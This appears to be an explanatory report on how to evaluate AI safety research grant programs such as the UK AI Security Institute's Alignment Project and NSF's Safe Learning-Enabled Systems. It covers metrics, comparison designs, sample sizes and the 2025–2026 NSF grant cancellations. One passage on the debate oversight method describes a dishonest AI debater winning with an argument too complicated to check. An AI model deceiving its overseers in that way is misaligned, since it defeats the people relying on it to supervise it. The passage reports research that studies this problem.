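A government can require progress reports in an award agreement, but it can't judge from them whether the program was worth its cost. The UK AI Security Institute says researchers in its Challenge Fund must report against "financial and non-financial performance metrics", and it normally pays them monthly after they submit milestone reports. This helps officials spot projects that have fallen behind. But a team can reach every milestone without making any AI system safer, or miss several because it discovered that a popular method doesn't work.

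To judge a whole program, officials should choose suitable measures and a fair comparison before the first call for proposals. Otherwise they may find years later that nobody kept the reviewers' scores or the rejected applicants' contact details.

### What each measure misses

The Alignment Project's first awards, as the UK AI Security Institute describes them, fund very different kinds of work. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what changes when a system remembers or forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behavior should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks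 them.

A program that counted only papers would favor the economists, who could succeed with one influential paper. The Stanford method matters mostly if developers train models with it, and LawZero can succeed only if its system works.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Other researchers noticed the work | Whether any AI system became safer |
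| Tools that developers adopt | The work was practical enough to use | Private use, and whether the tool catches serious faults |
| Findings that regulators use | The work affected a public decision | Confidential advice, and research that is ahead of any rule |
| Researchers who enter and stay in the field | The program added people | Whether they do good work |
| Approaches ruled out | Other teams can avoid a dead end | Failures that nobody writes up |

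Papers are the easiest result to count, but a machine learning paper often credits several funders. If four funders each claim the same paper, it is counted four times. Citations take years to accumulate and rise for everyone when a field grows quickly, so an evaluator should compare each paper with others from the same year on the same subject.

Download counts for software are even less reliable, because automated systems may download a package again every time they run. Funders would do better to ask developers whether they changed a model or a test because of the tool, although companies may not answer. AISI has an advantage because its own staff test models and could record each time they use a grantee's method.

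Britain already has a system for tracking research that affects policy. Universities write case studies of how their research changed something outside academia, and these counted for a quarter of the score in the 2021 national research assessment. The case studies describe effects that citation counts miss. But universities choose which ones to submit, so an official who reads only those can't tell how much research had no effect.

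Counting the researchers who stay in the field can mislead officials, because a program could keep more people without keeping the best ones. In 2019 Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared young scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with others who had narrowly missed one. A near miss made scientists more likely to leave the NIH system permanently, but those who persisted later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. Officials also have to decide how to count a grantee who joins OpenAI's safety team, since that person still works on safety but may no longer be free to publish.

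Ruling out an approach can save other teams years, but it is the hardest kind of result to count. Geoffrey Irving gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. At OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes to run experiments on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. Barnes fixed several weaknesses but got stuck on one, which was that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving says researchers still have no good solution, but anyone proposing a new form of debate now knows what problem it has to overcome.

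Irving thinks a finding that alignment is hard is "extremely valuable as a publication and should be celebrated as such". Researchers often don't publish such findings. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments that had passed peer review in one NSF-funded program. Experiments with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, mostly because researchers never wrote up the null results. A safety program could require each team to publish a short account of what it tried and why it stopped.

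### Comparing winners with applicants who just missed

Grant winners usually publish more than rejected applicants, but reviewers chose them partly because they were likely to publish more. To separate the effect of funding from the effect of selection, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared NIH applicants just above and just below the funding line, as Howell did in her study of energy grants. Their 2011 study covered applications from 1980 to 2000 and adjusted for the fact that NIH sometimes funds a lower-ranked application ahead of a higher-ranked one.

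"The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" found that a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, worth about $1.7 million on average, led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. The paper's explanation is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The study therefore compares winning this grant with whatever the rejected applicants got instead, and provides little evidence about what would happen if nobody funded medical research.

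A safety program can get a rough idea of additionality, meaning whether its grants produce research that would not have happened otherwise, by surveying the applicants it rejected. AISI rejected 41 of the 101 full proposals it received. It could ask those 41 teams whether they did the work anyway, how much of it they did, and who paid. If 30 had gone ahead with a foundation's money, AISI would have good reason to look for different applicants next time. The survey would take a few weeks and need no statistical analysis.

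Comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it takes preparation. The agency must record every proposal's score before discussing the budget, note each exception to the ranking, and get applicants' permission to follow their careers. The comparison also requires a ranking, which a program manager who picks projects by judgment may never produce.

### Random choice and independent review

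A partial lottery gives a cleaner comparison because chance alone decides which of the near-equal proposals win, so the agency doesn't have to assume that applicants on either side of a funding cutoff are alike. But the result applies only to the proposals in the draw, not to any top proposals that reviewers had already chosen to fund outright.

Independent reviewers can judge things that neither design measures well, such as whether a theorem is important or whether a test would catch a dangerous model. NSF has long used Committees of Visitors, groups of outside experts who examine how a program handled its proposals. A safety program could give a similar group the papers and software from both funded and rejected teams and ask which work a developer should use. The program would remove the funding acknowledgments first, but the field is so small that reviewers might still recognize some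 teams' work.

An agency could also pay a separate team to repeat the most important experiments. This is easier in AI than in medicine if the original team has released its code and used a model that is still available.

### What today's sample sizes allow

Current safety programs are too small to detect an effect like the one Jacob and Lefgren found. For two groups chosen by lottery, a standard approximation is:

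smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × spread × √(1/funded + 1/unfunded)

The spread is the standard deviation of the outcome, and the 2.8 gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For illustration, the table uses an average of six papers in three years for an unfunded team, with a standard deviation of five.

| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable rise in papers |
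|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, ten proposals on each side of the line | 10 | 10 | 104% |
| Alignment Project, if AISI had drawn 30 winners from the middle 51 | 30 | 21 | 66% |
| A program that draws 20 winners from 40 proposals a year for five years | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| Enough proposals to detect a 7 percent rise | 2,200 | 2,200 | 7% |

The first row is optimistic because a comparison at a funding line needs more cases than a lottery to be equally precise. NSF's first 11 projects would support even weaker conclusions. An evaluator can reduce the noise by accounting for how much each team published before it applied. If past output explained half the variation, the 33 percent in the third row would fall to about 23 percent. Agencies could also pool their results if they agreed on common measures, though the average might hide a good program among weak ones.

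Small programs should look for larger effects. If 90 percent of funded teams carried out their projects and only half of unfunded teams did, a lottery among 51 proposals would probably detect the difference. It could also detect a large difference in how many newcomers were still working on AI safety three years later. Both outcomes matter more to a new program than a few extra papers.

### What the first awards have produced

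Neither NSF nor AISI appears to have published an evaluation of its program, so the number of awards is still better documented than the results of the funded research.

NSF announced the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects in October 2023. Their terms are up to three or four years, so they would run until about late 2026 or late 2027. NSF requires grantees to write a short public account of the outcomes within 120 days of an award's end, so many of these accounts should appear in 2027 and 2028. They will be useful for finding papers and software, but grantees are describing their own work, and NSF posts the accounts without endorsing them.

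AISI announced the Alignment Project's awards in February 2026, so even a team that began immediately has had less than a year to work. The descriptions AISI published cover what the teams planned to do. It is too early to expect evidence that these grants made AI systems safer, but AISI could already report how many teams had hired the people they needed and how many lead researchers were new to alignment.

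### Why neither program has continued

NSF has archived the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which means it takes no new applications, but existing awards can continue. NSF had planned two years of funding and two deadlines, so the program seems to have ended on schedule. The last deadline was in January 2024, less than three months after NSF announced the first projects, so their results can't have had much to do with the decision not to hold a third competition.

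The UK government announced a second Alignment Project round along with the first awards. But by August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said on the project's website that a similar program was unlikely that year, without giving a reason. The most obvious possible reason is the loss of staff, since Irving and some of the team that ran the project announced Resolution in June. The government also disbanded AISI's parent department in July. Either event could have made a large competition hard to run, but neither Resolution's announcement nor Irving's *Reflections on AISI* connects his departure with the second round.

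There is no evidence that another organization has taken over the project. The idea that the AI Alignment Foundation did so may come from Granted AI's listing *AI Alignment Foundation Funding*, which puts the Alignment Project's text under the foundation's name and includes a warning that the listing may be outdated. The foundation describes itself as an American nonprofit founded by AE Studio. It lists AISI among the funders of its work but doesn't mention running AISI's competition. Resolution may later consider making grants to other groups, but that would be a private program with its own priorities.

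The Alignment Project's grantees can finish their work without a second round, but a team whose one-year project produces a promising result in 2027 may have to find funding for the next stage elsewhere.

### NSF's canceled grants

Closing a program to new applications does much less damage than canceling existing awards. In spring 2025, NSF began canceling grants for research on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025). Separately, the administration froze federal funding at several large universities.

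E&E News' *Trump's NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants* reported about 1,600 canceled NSF grants worth more than $1 billion. The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (2025) cited a count from the tracker Grant Witness of nearly 2,000 grants stopped midway, 420 of which had been reinstated. Excluding the reinstated grants leaves about 1,600, so the two counts probably agree.

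The dollar figures are harder to compare because part of each grant had usually been spent. Scott (2026) calculated in *NSF grant data update* that $762 million remained unspent on grants that were still terminated in June 2026. By then, NSF was carrying out a new round of terminations.

Courts have disagreed about what researchers can do.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Federal court in Northern California | Ordered NSF and other agencies to reinstate University of California researchers' grants while the case continued |
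| August 2025 | Federal court in New York | Refused to block the NSF terminations at the request of 16 states |
| September 2025 | Federal court in Washington, DC | Refused a similar request from physics teachers and other groups |
| July 2026 | Federal court in Massachusetts | Ruled that a change of policy can't retroactively alter a grant's terms to justify canceling it |
| November 2026 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear the administration's appeal over University of California grants |

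In the Washington case, Judge Jia Cobb concluded that challenges to past terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. That court mainly awards money for broken agreements and generally can't order an agency to restart a grant. Cobb also found that the groups had not shown that future terminations would cause irreparable harm or that their constitutional claims were likely to succeed. The case was still open in September 2026.

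The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving in place orders to restore roughly a billion dollars in grants, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). That sum covers more than NSF grants, since CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) describes cancellations by two federal agencies. The court's refusal set no national precedent, so a scientist at a university in Ohio can't rely on the result.

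The Massachusetts ruling, reported in Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*, may matter more to a new program. It suggests that an agency must keep to the terms under which it made an award. OMB's proposed grants rule could weaken that protection for future awards by writing a broader termination power into their original terms.

No published count separates AI safety research from the other canceled grants. NSF's first 11 safety projects were mostly on subjects such as robots and power systems, far from the topics NSF targeted. A study of how AI systems spread false information would have been at much greater risk. The freezes at whole universities, however, could stop a project on any subject. Someone could count the canceled safety grants by comparing NSF's list of safety awards with the grant table that Grant Witness publishes. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week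 of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) also gives counts by institution, but those can't be used to identify individual safety projects.

### What a sudden stop does to a team

Most of a grant pays for people, who can't wait long without salaries. In a 2024 study, Wei Yang Tham and colleagues linked university payments to US tax and census records to study the effects of NIH funding lapses of more than 30 days. In laboratories with a single main NIH grant, an interruption made workers 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely to have no job in the United States. About half of those without US jobs appeared to leave the country permanently. Workers who kept jobs in the United States earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

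These were delays, often in laboratories that expected the money to return. A termination is probably worse. An alignment team would also lose its computing credits and perhaps its access to a company's private model. By the time a court restored the grant, the company might have withdrawn that version of the model.

Reinstating a grant doesn't bring back the lost months. NSF's *Updates on priorities* includes a question about whether reinstated awards would get later end dates to make up for them. Some scientists, including researchers with canceled NSF grants, weren't sure their money would return at all. AIP reported that one postdoctoral researcher had "no idea" whether she would receive the remaining four years of a five-year NIH award, even after a court ruling had marked it for reinstatement. These cases might reasonably deter a mathematician from moving into AI safety.

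### Ending a weak program quickly

There is still a good case for closing a program that isn't working. Each extra year of the $36 million example program would cost as much as 40 three-year projects elsewhere. It would also occupy reviewers and experienced researchers, who are scarce. Companies in this field can solve a problem before a call for proposals closes, so a program may lose its purpose even when every team is doing what it promised. ARIA decided this had happened to part of Safeguarded AI.

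Closing a program too early can also forfeit benefits that take years to appear. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years, so a review at two years would have missed the benefit. Officials can avoid some mistakes by planning each decision around the evidence they are likely to have by then.

| Time | Evidence available | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
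| After the first call | Number of good proposals, and whether rejected teams found other money | Rewrite the call or cancel the next one |
| Second year | Hiring, access to models and early failures | Help, redirect or stop individual projects |
| Third or fourth year | Independent review of papers, tools and negative results | Expand the program or close it to new applicants |
| Fifth year and later | Comparison with near misses, and who is still in the field | Decide whether to use the same design again |

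An agency can close a program to new applicants without canceling existing grants. If the example program paid for its awards in full up front and held no competition after its third year, 80 projects would still be running in the fourth year and 40 in the fifth, with no further spending on awards. Students could finish their degrees, and evaluators could see how the projects turned out.

Individual projects sometimes need to stop sooner, for instance because of fraud, a safety hazard or a result that makes the remaining work pointless. For these cases, the agreement could guarantee several months of salaries, time to publish the data, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. Three months of pay for a postdoc and a doctoral student might cost $50,000, a small part of a $900,000 award.
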